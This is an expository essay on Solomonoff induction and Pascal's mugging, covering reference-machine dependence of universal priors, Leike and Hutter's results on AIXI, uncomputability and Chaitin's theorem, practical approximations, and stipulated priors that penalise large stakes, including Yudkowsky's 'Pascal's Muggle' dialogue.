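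Changing the machine doesn't make the expected-utility sum finite either, because the dominance proof applies to every universal prior. A ceiling on utility does make the sum finite, but the decision still depends on the machine. With the ceiling from the earlier example, an agent pays the stranger if its machine assigns the story a probability of 10^−10 but refuses if the probability is 10^−130.

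### A prior that enforces a policy

The choice of reference machine can also ruin the decisions of an agent whose rewards always lie between 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this for AIXI, the ideal agent introduced earlier, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. For any computable policy (a rule that specifies an action for every possible history), they construct a universal prior that makes AIXI follow that policy as long as the rewards it expects from doing so stay above some small number.

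They start with an ordinary universal prior over environments, ξ, and define a new environment, ν. As long as the agent obeys π, ν behaves exactly as ξ predicts. After the first disobedient action, ν gives a reward of 0 for ever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The new prior is

ξ' = ½ × ν + (ε/2) × ξ

It is still universal, because every environment with a positive weight in ξ keeps a positive weight.

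While the agent obeys, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so the odds between them stay at 1 to ε. If ε is 0.01, the agent remains about 99% confident that disobedience leads to hell. Disobeying is then worth at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, even if it would bring the maximum reward in every other environment. Obeying is worth more than 0.01, so the agent obeys and never learns whether disobedience really leads to hell.

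The policy could be to pay every stranger, refuse every stranger, or do nothing. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. AIXI sticks to π and averages 1/3, although guessing at random would average 1/2. This doesn't contradict the results about accurate prediction, because the agent learns what happens when it follows π, and its errors are about the actions it doesn't take.

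Leike and Hutter use a similar method to build a machine that makes all opposite threats cancel. Each of its programs begins with m random bits, which the machine uses to scramble the agent's first m actions. All the scrambles have the same probability, so an agent with a lifetime of m steps expects the same reward whatever it does. This cancels the stranger's threat exactly, but it also removes the agent's reasons for any other choice, such as eating.

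An agent could avoid some of this dependence by not maximising expected utility. Under Thompson sampling, it picks one environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then picks again. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves that this strategy's value converges to that of the best policy. The agent would also nearly always refuse the stranger, because it would hardly ever pick a world in which he was honest. But the guarantee is about the long run, and the bound on total losses along the way assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes, which it couldn't do if its refusal had let 3↑↑↑↑3 people die.

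### Looking for a natural machine

U_bad and the obedient AIXI's machine both look contrived, which suggests ruling out contrived machines, but that requires a definition of "contrived". In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter calls formally identifying natural universal machines the most important open problem he lists, and probably the hardest.

One proposal is to accept only machines with a short interpreter on some reference machine, and perhaps to require the converse too. This would exclude U_bad if U_nice is the reference machine, but not if U_bad is, since U_bad can run its own programs without an interpreter. Leike and Hutter therefore object that the proposal only moves the choice to the reference machine. Their own construction also shows that short interpreters limit the constant without preventing a prior from dictating what the agent does. When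 ε is 0.01, the machine that enforces π needs only 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine. In the other direction, the interpreter consists of little more than descriptions of π, ε and the ordinary machine, which can be short if π is as simple as doing nothing.

Müller tried to avoid choosing a reference machine. U_bad can imitate U_nice after reading one bit, whereas U_nice needs about a million bits to imitate U_bad. He therefore imagined a random walk among universal machines. At each step, the current machine reads a random bit and becomes whatever machine it now imitates, and the walk skips any bit that would destroy universality. If unnatural machines are hard to imitate, the walk should rarely visit them. The long-run share of time at each machine (the stationary distribution) could then serve as its weight in an average of all the universal priors.

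No stationary distribution exists. Müller proves this with an endless chain of universal machines, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Machine M_i reads i bits, turns into an ordinary machine if they are all zeros, and otherwise turns into M_(i+1). The chances of continuing along the chain are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, which multiply to about 0.29. A walk that reaches M₁ therefore has at least about a 29% chance of never returning, and in the long run the probability of being at any particular machine falls to zero. Some restricted sets of machines do have a stationary distribution, but someone has to choose the set.

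Müller also gives a broader argument that every such attempt must fail. If we apply any computable one-to-one rearrangement of strings to the output of every machine, the machines can still imitate each other with programs of exactly the same length. A method based only on how machines imitate each other therefore can't distinguish a machine from its rearranged counterpart. Flipping every bit after the tenth is one such rearrangement, so the method can't favour green over grue.

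Müller interprets a rearrangement as renaming the things that the strings describe, and argues that any way of encoding the world as strings involves an arbitrary choice of names. His argument is convincing against methods that use only the mathematics of computation to choose a language. Someone could still choose a language based on the laws of physics, or on the concepts that humans find easy to learn, but they would then have to explain why that language should also determine how probable a world outside known physics is.

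Another approach is to average over the machines with weights chosen in advance. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young 2026) proves that if every universal machine has a positive weight, these averages form exactly the class of ordinary universal priors. Any such average is therefore equivalent to the prior of some single machine, so choosing the weights replaces choosing the machine. In practice, an agent with many separate sets of data can benefit from shifting weight towards machines that have predicted well, but this doesn't help in a first encounter with a stranger.

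*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that people could agree on a machine as a Schelling point, an option that each person chooses because they expect everyone else to choose it. They could still write programs in their favourite languages and use interpreters to translate them. The agreement would let agents check each other's reasoning, and it would stop anyone from changing languages after hearing the stranger's offer. But the choice of machine would be a stipulation, and a community could just as easily agree on a gruesome one.

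None of these proposals fixes the constant without a stipulation. Sterkenburg explains that this is hard to avoid because choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing the weights in a mixture of hypotheses, which the universal prior was supposed to determine. He suspects that any argument for one machine will turn out to be an argument for a particular bias about what the world is like. Such an argument may be good, but it can't be derived from program length. Two agents could each choose a reasonable language before meeting the stranger, follow the theory faithfully, and still disagree about whether to pay.

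## What can and cannot be calculated

Two agents who agreed on a programming language would share a universal prior, which would give the stranger's story a definite probability, but they could not compute that probability. Searching through programs could show them that it is higher than they thought, but not that it is as low as they would like.

### Searching for short programs

We cannot reliably find K(x) by running every program in order of length until one prints x, because some programs never halt. A 30-bit program that has run for a year without finishing might still print x tomorrow, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually halt.

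No program can calculate the complexity of every string. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. A second program could use it to check every string in turn and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. Specifying the number one million takes 40 bits, including markers, so the second program might be about 10,100 bits long in total. This is a contradiction, because no program of a million bits or fewer can print a string with that complexity.

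A program can approach K(x) from above. It runs all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and records the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This length falls whenever a shorter program prints x, and it reaches K(x) after some finite time, but the procedure does not indicate when this has happened.

Kolmogorov complexity can be approximated from above, but the probability M(x) is approximated from below. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, describe a running total that grows by 2^−|p| each time a program p finishes printing x. The total rises towards M(x) without exceeding it, so it is a lower bound at every stage. Finding a 300-bit program for x therefore shows that M(x) is at least 2^−300.

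An upper bound on M(x) would have to account for every program still running. Suppose the programs that have printed x have a total weight of 10^−20, and programs with a total weight of 10^−3 have yet to halt or print anything. M(x) could then be anywhere from 10^−20 to slightly more than 10^−3. Waiting longer may not help much, because many of the remaining programs will run for ever, and ruling them out would require a proof that they will never print x. Showing that M(x) is below 10^−13 means ruling out all but a 10^−13 share of random programs.

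The agent who meets the stranger is in a worse position, because it needs a conditional probability, which is a ratio of two such totals. Suppose its search has found honest-stranger programs with a total weight of 2^−1,300 and lying-stranger programs with a total weight of 2^−1,000. The odds of honesty are then 2^−300 to 1. If it next finds an honest program of 1,020 bits, the odds rise to about 2^−20 to 1. If it then finds a lying program of 900 bits, they fall to about 2^−120 to 1. Each total can only rise as the search continues, but the ratio can move either way, so the current estimate is neither a lower bound nor an upper bound.

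Leike and Hutter classify several versions of the prior by how well an ordinary program can approach them:

| Quantity | What a program can produce |
|---|---|
| M(x) | Estimates that only rise, and converge to the true value |
| M of the next bit, given the data so far | Estimates that converge, but may rise or fall on the way |
| The normalised prior | Estimates that converge, but may rise or fall on the way |
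| M without the programs that stop printing | On some universal machines, no estimates that converge |

Leike and Hutter compare the procedure for calculating the probability of the next bit to an anytime algorithm. The user can stop it at any time and take the current answer, which will be close to the truth if the procedure has run for long enough, but the user doesn't know how long that is.

### What a proof could show

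When searching fails, people can sometimes prove that a program never halts, and they have settled every case for very short programs. By settling the 39-bit record in Tromp's lambda calculus, researchers also showed, in effect, that any number larger than the record needs at least 40 bits in that language. In the early 1970s, Gregory Chaitin discovered a limit to what such proofs can establish.

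*On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) states Chaitin's incompleteness theorem for any formal theory T that is consistent, contains some basic arithmetic, and has theorems that a program can list. For each such theory there is a number c such that, for every particular string x,

T does not prove that K(x) > c

The proof resembles the argument that K cannot be calculated. It uses a program that lists the theorems of T until it finds one of the form "K(x) > 5,026", and then prints x. If the description of T and the search instructions take 5,000 bits, and the number 5,026 takes 26 bits (13 binary digits plus markers), the whole program has 5,026 bits. If T proved that some string had a complexity above 5,026, this program would find the theorem and print the string, whose complexity would therefore be at most 5,026.

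The theorem would then be false. The program's run is a finite calculation that T can verify step by step, so T would prove both that the string has a 5,026-bit program and that it has none. If T is consistent, it therefore proves no such theorem.

In this example c is 5,026, only slightly more than the length of the description of T. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) likewise puts c at roughly the complexity of the theory. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) roughly estimates that c is at most 100,000 for formal arithmetic and set theory under most natural choices.

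This limits what anyone can prove about small priors. The shortest program for x contributes 2^−K(x) to the universal prior m(x), so a proof that m(x) was below 2^−100,000 would also prove that K(x) was above 100,000. If c is 100,000, then T can't prove that any particular output has a universal prior below 2^−100,000, which is about 10^−30,103. Nor can T prove this of a hypothesis that covers many worlds. The hypothesis is at least as probable as each world it covers, so a proof that "the stranger is honest" had a prior below the limit would also prove that each particular world in which he is honest had one.

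A particular string here means one written out bit by bit. T can prove that the first string with a complexity above a million has a complexity above a million, because that is true by definition, but it can't prove this about the same string when it is written out.

The lack of a proof hardly matters when the offer is a googolplex of lives, because the honest stranger's universal prior is already so high that an agent that values every life equally can't refuse the offer. Probabilities around 2^−1,000 are a more interesting case. If c is anywhere near 100,000, Chaitin's theorem allows a proof that an output has a prior that low, but doesn't guarantee one. Such a proof would have to rule out every program of fewer than 1,000 bits. In the lambda calculus, people have so far dealt with programs of up to 39 bits.

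Even the value of c depends on the programming language. Chaitin interpreted c as reflecting how much information the theory contains. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) reports Raatikainen's objection that, for any fixed theory, one can choose a reference machine on which c is zero. On that machine, the theory can't prove that any particular string has a complexity above zero.

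This is consistent with the counting argument, which shows that nearly all long strings are complex. Suppose someone tosses a coin 200,000 times and records the results. The chance that some program of 100,000 bits or fewer prints that string is below 2^−99,999, so the person can be practically certain that the string's complexity is above 100,000. But *Around Kolmogorov complexity* points out that neither arithmetic nor set theory can prove this.

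The statement "K(x) > c" is true of all but finitely many strings, but T can't prove it for any of them. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* adds that no algorithm can take a description of a theory and return a string for which the statement is both true and unprovable. Counting therefore shows that complex strings are common without identifying any of them. We can be confident in the coin example because we know that a coin produced the string. Someone picked out the stranger's world by describing it, not by tossing coins, so an argument about typical strings tells us little about it.

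### A pattern for every computable prior to miss

An agent that can't calculate the universal prior might settle for a similar prior that it can calculate. In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed the limits of any such prior while criticizing Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a logic of induction. As Sterkenburg presents the argument, no computable method of prediction can eventually detect every computable pattern.

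Let p be any computable prior over sequences of bits. Putnam's construction produces a sequence, D, that p can't learn:

1. Write a 0.
2. Calculate the probability that p gives to the next bit being a 1.
3. If this is below 1/2, write a 1. Otherwise, write a 0.
4. Go back to step 2.

A program can carry out these steps because p is computable, so D is a computable pattern. But after the first bit, p never gives the next bit of D a probability above 1/2. Each new bit therefore at least halves the probability p gives the sequence so far, so the probability p gives all of D is zero.

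For example, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next bit a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being a 1 after n bits, k of them ones. After the opening 0 this is 1/3, so D continues with a 1. The probability is then 2/4, so D continues with a 0, and then 2/5, so the next bit is a 1. D alternates between 0 and 1 forever, a simple pattern that Laplace's rule never captures.

The universal prior M avoids this problem only because it is uncomputable. If a program could calculate M, a similar construction would give a computable sequence whose first t bits had a probability of at most 2^−t under M. But by dominance, M gives every initial segment of a computable sequence, however long, a probability of at least some fixed w > 0. These bounds contradict each other once 2^−t is smaller than w, which is how Leike and Hutter prove that M is uncomputable.

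Sterkenburg uses a variation on the argument to show that a program can't even approximate the universal prior's predictions from below. If one could, we could build a sequence by adding ones until the program's rising estimate of the probability of another 1 passes 1/2, then adding a 0, and repeating these steps forever. The estimate must pass 1/2 each time because a sequence that continues with endless ones is computable. The sequence we build is also computable, so the universal prior is supposed to learn it, yet the prior gives a 1 more than 1/2 probability everywhere a 0 appears.

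Anyone who uses an approximation has to stop calculating at some point and act on the current estimate. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, so Putnam's argument applies to it. Sterkenburg argues that if no computable rule decides, the predictor could never really be computed.

### Neth's dilemma

Advocates of the universal prior appeal to convergence to answer the problem of language and to approximation to answer the problem of uncomputability. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth argues that they can't use both answers together.

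Universal priors are guaranteed to converge because they all assign probability zero to the same events. An approximation that someone can actually use is a computable prior, so by Putnam's argument it assigns probability zero to some computable sequence. Another approximation may assign that sequence a positive probability, and then the theorem that guarantees convergence does not apply to the pair.

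For example, Putnam's construction produces an endless sequence of zeros for a prior that treats every bit as a fair coin toss. An agent with this prior gives the next zero a probability of 1/2, however many zeros it has already seen. A second computable prior puts half its weight on endless zeros and half on the fair coin. After a hundred zeros, an agent with the second prior is almost certain that the next bit will be a 0.

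More data can even make agents disagree more. Neth cites a 2018 result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If one agent's prior assigns a positive probability to something that another agent's prior rules out, the first prior must also assign a positive probability to the two agents ending up in maximal disagreement as they observe the same data.

Agreeing on a programming language doesn't restore the guarantee, because two agents can still cut off the calculation in different ways. They could require all acceptable approximations to assign probability zero to the same events. Those approximations would converge, but they would all exclude certain computable patterns before any data came in, and the universal prior was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

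An anonymous referee suggested to Neth that the approximations need not be the agent's probabilities. The agent could hold the universal prior and use approximations only to report it, just as an engineer uses 3.14159 without believing that it is π. Neth replies that a physical agent can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior, so it is unclear what it would mean for the agent to hold the universal prior. The comparison with π is also weak because calculations of π come with a limit on the error, so the engineer knows how many digits to trust, but an estimate of a conditional probability under the universal prior has no such limit.

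The choice of cutoff could also affect how an agent responds to the stranger. Suppose the cutoff is 10^20 steps. A program that simulates 3↑↑↑↑3 people before it prints the agent's next observation gets a probability of zero, but one that prints the whole conversation first and simulates the people only after the agent refuses keeps its full weight. It would be odd for the agent's decision to depend on the order of a program's steps. A later section considers whether long running times are a good reason to lower a prior.

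### How small a probability the approximations reach

The easiest way to approximate Kolmogorov complexity is with a file compressor. If it reduces x to a file of 1,000 bits, the file and the decompressor together make a program for x, so K(x) is at most 1,000 bits plus the length of the decompressor. The resulting probability estimates can be arbitrarily small. A file that won't shrink below a million bits gets an estimate of about 2^−1,000,000. But the first million binary digits of π won't shrink either, and a program of a few thousand bits can calculate them, so the estimate for those digits is too low by a factor of more than 2^990,000. Compressors are also of little use for short strings, where *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* shows that they fail to distinguish most of the complexity values.

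Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2014), in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, followed the definition of the universal prior more closely by counting how often small Turing machines print each string. They used symmetries to cover all 26,559,922,791,424 machines with five states and two symbols without running every one. They stopped any machine still running after 500 steps, nearly five times the longest run of a four-state machine that halts. They divided the number of machines that printed a string by the number that halted, and took minus the base-2 logarithm of this frequency as the string's complexity. The coding theorem justifies this up to a constant, although for short strings the constant may be as large as the complexity itself.

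The lowest nonzero frequency this kind of count can give is one machine out of all of them, or about 4 × 10^−14. Adding a sixth state would multiply the number of machines by about 3,600 but lower this minimum by only 12 bits. The cutoff also excludes every machine that halts after more than 500 steps, including the five-state champion, which runs for 47,176,870 steps.

Leyva-Acosta, Acuña Yeomans and Hernandez-Quiroz (2024), in *An Additively Optimal Interpreter for Approximating Kolmogorov Prefix Complexity*, used a small programming language instead of Turing machines. A desktop computer ran every program of up to 40 bits, each with a time limit, in 51.7 hours. A 40-bit program has a weight of 2^−40, so the search can't detect probabilities much below one in a trillion. How closely the estimates agreed with those from Turing machines depended heavily on whether the researchers compared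 all the strings or only strings of the same length.

A search that stops at 40 bits covers only very short programs. One of the researchers' sample programs calculates 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Its position in their list of all programs in the language is a 90-digit number, which takes nearly 600 bits to write in their encoding. There are surely shorter programs that output 120, but the search can't reach this one, let alone a program for a universe with people in it.

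Neural networks can handle longer outputs. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained networks to predict what random programs would print. The programs used a language with seven instructions, ran for at most 1,000 steps and printed up to 256 symbols. Training used 64 million sequences, in 500,000 rounds of 128. Larger networks generally predicted better, and some of what they had learned carried over to other tasks.

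With unlimited data and a network capable of representing the answer, the method would converge to a time-limited version of the universal prior. The researchers say they can't guarantee that their actual networks are universal in Solomonoff's sense. They also prove that a prior can still be universal when some random programs are favoured over others. In their language, this produced 137 times as many interesting programs. But the resulting prior belongs to a different reference machine, so favouring programs for efficiency also changes the reference language.

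The 64 million sequences contained at most about 16 billion symbols, so an event with a chance much smaller than 1 in 16 billion at any given step probably never occurred in training. The network still gives such an event a probability, but training does almost nothing to correct it. Suppose a symbol's true probability is 10^−30 and the network gives it 10^−10. This error adds an average of only about 10^−10 to the score that training reduces. For an agent with 10^20 lives at stake, the same error would raise the expected loss from almost nothing to ten billion lives.

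The network's probability for an unseen event therefore depends on how it extrapolates, and it doesn't always extrapolate reliably. When Grau-Moya and colleagues tested Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences four times as long as the training sequences, the networks failed to generalise on two other kinds of data.

Later projects still use random programs but choose them differently. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) starts from the same idea of feeding random bits to a universal machine. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), a generator searches for programs to use as training data. Every program runs within fixed limits and prints an output of bounded length. Using a generator may well be a better way to train a predictor, but it makes the frequencies in the training data depend on the generator's choices as well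 as on program length.

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) and *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) also disagree about whether ordinary language models approximate the universal prior. The question is somewhat less interesting because, as Sterkenburg observes, any computable predictor approximates the prior of some universal machine under some set of limits. So being an approximation in this sense is no reason to trust a predictor's very small probabilities.

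### Guessing the length of an imagined program

Nobody has applied any of these methods to the stranger's story, and it is hard to see how anyone could. A compressor needs a file, and no one has a file of the world outside the simulation. When people estimate the complexity of "a being outside our simulation", they imagine a program and guess its length. The 1,000-bit difference between an honest stranger and a liar in the earlier example was a guess of this kind.

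Such guesses can draw on real knowledge, as in Yudkowsky's comparison of Thor with Maxwell's equations. A careful person might break the stranger's story into parts, such as the laws of the outer universe, the being's powers and its interest in five dollars, and estimate how many bits each part needs.

A person who wants to refuse needs a lower bound on the total complexity, and even a finished program would give only an upper bound. The usual argument for a lower bound is that no one can think of a shorter program, which is weak evidence. For example, someone who didn't recognise the digits of π would find no short program for them, even though one exists.

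A program could produce the being's mind indirectly, by stating some simple laws for the outer universe and running them until intelligent beings evolved. It would then need only enough extra bits to pick out this being and its simulation from everything else in that universe. People may overlook this program and picture one that describes the mind directly, which could take 10^15 bits if it had to copy out something like a human brain. The number of extra bits the indirect program needs depends on how common such beings and simulations are in the outer universe, which no one has observed.

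These uncertainties are large enough to matter even for an agent whose utilities have a ceiling. In the earlier example, where value stayed nearly proportional up to about 10^50 lives, the agent had to know whether the stranger's story was more or less probable than about 2^−176. Someone who thinks the stranger's honesty takes 150 more bits to describe than a lie should pay, and someone who thinks it takes 200 more should refuse. They can compare their reasons for each part of the estimate, and one of them may change their mind, but they can't check either estimate by calculation.

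## Setting the probability low by stipulation

An agent that cannot calculate the probability of the stranger's story could stipulate one. If the stranger promises to save N lives, the agent gives his honesty a probability low enough that the offer is never worth five dollars. A probability of 1/N would be too high, because the expected gain would be one life, which is worth far more than five dollars. If the five dollars would otherwise have a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a life, as in the earlier example, the probability has to be below 1/(1,000 × N). This rule needs no programming language or search through programs, and anyone can apply it as soon as they hear N.

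### Promises that lose credibility as they grow

In *Counting on numbers*, Baumann (2009) defends something like this in reply to Bostrom. He starts with a game in which two players each name a number and the higher number wins, so nobody wants to go first. In a second game, one player names n, the other then names m, and the second player wins if m × 1/n is greater than 1. This is the same game, because the product is greater than 1 exactly when m is greater than n. Bostrom's mugger wins a version of it with utilities because Pascal names his probability before the mugger names a utility.

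Baumann advises Pascal to hear the promise before naming a probability, and to believe bigger promises less. Baumann also points out that Bostrom's Pascal does this early in the dialogue, when he rates a payment of 20,000 livres as much less likely than one of 100, and that the mugger does not object. *Pascal's Mugging and the Order of Quantification* treats the mistake as logical. For every promise there may be a probability low enough to justify refusing it, but it doesn't follow that one probability is low enough for every promise.

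Lowering the probability as the promise grows protects Pascal only if the probability falls fast enough. Suppose he gives a promise of 100 livres a chance of 1 in 1,000 and halves the chance each time the promise grows tenfold. A promise of 100,000 livres then has a chance of 1 in 8,000 and an expected value of 12.5 livres, which is more than the 10 livres in his wallet. As *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* explains, the mugger can always win by raising the offer if the probability shrinks more slowly than the promise grows. If it shrinks at least as fast and Pascal rejects a small offer, he can reject every larger one, but he needs a reason for choosing that rate.

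Doubts about the mugger's wealth are a reason, up to a point, to think he is less likely to keep a larger promise, since few people own 20,000 livres and fewer own a billion. But if he claims magical powers, *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* objects to Baumann, he would use the same powers to keep a large promise as a small one, so Pascal's confidence should depend on whether the powers exist. This fits the earlier point about program length, since a description of the stranger's powers doesn't get longer when he offers more lives. Real powers might have limits, and a bigger promise is more likely to exceed them. But to refuse for that reason, the agent would have to be certain, to within about one part in N, that the powers run out before N.

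The laws of probability don't require the decline either. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues that nobody can coherently fix one probability in advance for every promise, partly because infinitely many nonzero probabilities could have no sensible sum. But infinitely many nonzero probabilities can have a sensible sum (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1), and these don't need to be added anyway, since each is the chance that the mugger will deliver N days if he promises N days. If there is a 10^−16 chance that he is a wizard who keeps every promise, all of these conditional probabilities can be 10^−16 at once. Baumann may be right that a probability that ignores the size of the promise is "extremely implausible", but it isn't contradictory.

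*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues for a strictly proportional rule on the grounds that, if the probability falls faster than the promise grows, an agent may reject a large offer but accept it when it is split into smaller ones. Suppose twenty dollars are worth one happy day to an agent, and it gives a promise of N days a probability of 1/N². It rejects an offer of 2,000,000 days for twenty dollars, because the expected gain is 1/2,000,000 of a day. If the stranger offers 1,000 days for a penny, the expected gain is a thousandth of a day, twice what the penny is worth, so the agent accepts. After 2,000 such deals, it has paid twenty dollars for a promise of 2,000,000 days. This objection is not decisive, because an agent that knew all the offers were coming could judge them as a single promise, but the agent's decisions still depend on how it groups the offers.

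Treating every probability below some cutoff as zero is worse. Someone who ignores any chance of 1/20 or less will accept a bet on a twenty-sided die that wins a penny on nineteen faces and loses everything they own on the twentieth.

### An assumption like Occam's razor

Defenders of a stipulated prior do best to admit that it is an assumption. An agent that values every life equally has no ceiling on its utility. Unless its prior penalises large stakes, its expected-utility sum diverges and it can't compare any two actions. Defenders can argue that the agent should therefore adopt the penalty as a starting point, much as people adopt Occam's razor.

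As in the earlier example of the hundred zeros, an agent that treats every bit as a fair coin toss learns nothing from a long run. To learn from experience, it has to favour some sequences before it sees any data, and it can't justify that preference from experience without relying on the preference itself. If the agent may assume that the world is simple because it couldn't learn without that assumption, perhaps it may also assume that the stakes are modest if it needs to in order to make choices at all.

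The assumption also lets the agent act on ordinary long shots. A voter in a close election among ten million people has perhaps a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the result, which will affect about ten million people. A penalty of one in ten million is only about 23 bits, and polls and past results can easily provide that much evidence. The agent rejects only the argument that it must act on some enormous effect because it can't rule that effect out.

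But an agent that expects the wrong patterns will see its predictions fail, whereas one that wrongly assumes modest stakes may never observe the people it ignores. An agent in a world with unlimited stakes might also receive excellent evidence about them and be able to act on it. Defenders of the modest-stakes assumption therefore can't conclude, as they sometimes do, that such an agent was doomed anyway.

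Some defenders go further and give infinite stakes a probability of exactly zero. An agent with this prior could wake up in what looked like the biblical heaven, live there for thousands of years, and still have to be certain that it would end.

### When the sky opens

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky describes a dialogue in which an agent with a stipulated prior does receive excellent evidence. The agent tells a stranger that it has about a one-in-a-googolplex chance of being able to help a googolplex people. The stranger's shabby clothes turn into black robes full of tiny galaxies, and a gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky and shows him at a keyboard. People in the next street scream, so they evidently see it too. The agent concedes that the stranger may well be running the simulation. It still refuses to believe that he will save a googolplex people, although he only has to press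 a green button, and he vanishes without pressing it.

The agent's arithmetic is correct. Raising a prior of one over a googolplex to even odds takes a likelihood ratio of a googolplex to one, which is

log₂ 10^(10^100) = 10^100 × log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 × 10^100 bits

Yudkowsky allows a person one megabit of sensory data per second for a century, with at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of error in each bit. That is about 3.2 × 10^15 bits of data, and the chance of error limits each bit to a likelihood ratio of about a trillion to one, so a lifetime of evidence could reach about 10^(4 × 10^16) to one. Yudkowsky's own ceiling is much higher, at 10^(10^26) to one, or about 3.3 × 10^26 bits of evidence. With that much evidence per lifetime, the agent would still need 10^74 lifetimes to reach even odds.

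Later in the essay, Yudkowsky notices that an agent can disbelieve the stranger and still pay him. Suppose its prior that the stranger is honest is 1/(1,000,000 × N). Before the sky opens, the offer is worth a millionth of a life, which is less than the thousandth of a life the five dollars could otherwise save. If the gap in the sky is a billion times more likely when the stranger is honest, the offer becomes worth 1,000 lives, and the agent pays the five dollars regardless of N. The agent is still practically certain that the money will do no good. Yudkowsky finds this behaviour less stupid than the first agent's, but the state of mind behind it makes him nervous.

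With a steeper rule, the agent doesn't even behave sensibly. If its prior is 1/N² and N is a googolplex, even a likelihood ratio of 10^(10^26) leaves the offer worth almost nothing. The prior is fully dogmatic, because no evidence the agent could receive would make it accept.

The low prior also affects the agent's beliefs about matters unrelated to strangers. In another scene, the agent works at a physics institute, and a colleague brings it some simple equations that explain dark energy and exactly fit petabytes of telescope data. The agent calculates that the equations would allow humanity's descendants to create about a googolplex people. Because humanity could destroy itself first, people alive now would be able to affect all of those lives, so the agent concludes that the equations must be wrong. The colleague asks whether her own actions might have no net effect on that future, down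 to the googolth decimal place. The agent thinks not. Only about a hundred billion people have ever lived, so her share of the influence can hardly be less than one part in ten trillion.

A more careful Bayesian agent might keep the equations and add that humanity will certainly die out, or that something will stop its descendants from using dark energy. This addition might take a few hundred bits, which is negligible compared with a googol, and the agent would then predict the telescope data as well as its colleague does. But it would have to be certain of an obstacle for which it has no evidence, and if engineers removed that obstacle, it would have to become certain of another.

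### Simple truths that take forever to learn

The learning bound gives a rough measure of this drawback. The universal prior's total error is at most 693 in a world with a 1,000-bit program, but the limit rises to about 2.3 × 10^100 for a world with a prior weight of one over a googolplex.

This is only an upper limit, and the agent may do much better, as it does with the telescope data. But any prior that keeps expected utility finite for every computable utility function will be extremely slow to learn some simple truths.

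Imagine a beacon that flashes a number n in binary over and over. The agent's instrument misreads one bit in a trillion. The agent starts out at least 50% confident that the beacon is dead, in which case every flash is a misreading. Let q(n) be its prior probability that the beacon is really sending n, and let g be any computable function with whole-number values, however fast it grows. One computable utility function gives a value of 2^g(n) to every world in which the beacon sends n. For the expected utility to be finite, q(n) × 2^g(n) has to shrink to zero, so from some n onwards

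q(n) < 2^−g(n)

The agent then needs more than g(n) − 1 bits of evidence to think the beacon is more likely to be sending n than to be dead. Each reading provides at most about 40 bits, so the agent needs more than (g(n) − 1)/40 readings. If g(n) is 3↑↑n, nobody could ever take that many. Specifying n takes only a little more than log₂ n bits, and an agent with the universal prior would need roughly that many bits of evidence, plus a constant.

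A prior designed for one utility function does less damage, because it has to be low only where that function is large. But then the agent's beliefs depend on its values. Given the same data, a physicist who cares about future people would have to reject the dark-energy equations or believe in an obstacle, while one who cares only about people now alive could accept the equations as they stand.

### Working backwards from imagined evidence

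People who think some experience would persuade them of a claim can calculate how low their present probability for it could be. The statistician I. J. Good called this method the device of imaginary results. *I need help* describes how the physicist E. T. Jaynes taught it, using a Mr Smith who claims to be telepathic. The reader imagines evidence that would leave them undecided, then works back to the prior. For example, someone who would be undecided after Smith correctly named ten random digits, with cheating ruled out, must have started with a probability of about 1 in 10 billion that he was telepathic.

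The same can be done with the stranger. Imagine that he pulls the agent through a portal and takes it on a journey of several days through other dimensions, where everything turns out as he said. Call this experience E, and let H be the hypothesis that he is honest. Let R be the hypothesis that random motions of matter have thrown together a brain that is merely having these experiences. If the agent would end the journey thinking H more likely than R, then by Bayes' rule

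P(H) × P(E | H) > P(R) × P(E | R)

Since P(E | H) can't exceed 1, P(H) must be greater than P(R) × P(E | R). Suppose P(R) is 10^(−10^66), and the journey consists of a trillion bits of experience, which a random brain would have with probability 2^(−10^12). Multiplying the two probabilities lowers the exponent of −10^66 by only about 3 × 10^11, so P(H) must be above roughly 10^(−10^66). A googolplex of lives multiplied by that probability is still, for practical purposes, a googolplex.

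Yudkowsky's stranger uses a quicker version of the argument. If no experience can have a likelihood ratio above 10^(10^26), and some experience could bring a person to even odds on the story, then that person must already give it a probability of at least about 10^(−10^26). The stranger can then promise to save enough lives to make paying the five dollars worthwhile.

### Deciding that the prior was wrong

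Yudkowsky refuses to pay just because he can imagine a miracle. If the sky really opened, he would hand over the five dollars and listen carefully to an explanation of how his prior had been wrong. He would then be revising the prior itself rather than making an ordinary Bayesian update. He compares this to mathematics, where a reasoner with limited computing power doesn't know everything that its axioms imply. It might give a theorem X a probability of 50%, then see a lemma Y from which X obviously follows and give X and Y together 90%. That is higher than the probability it gave X alone earlier, because it has since learned more about what its axioms imply.

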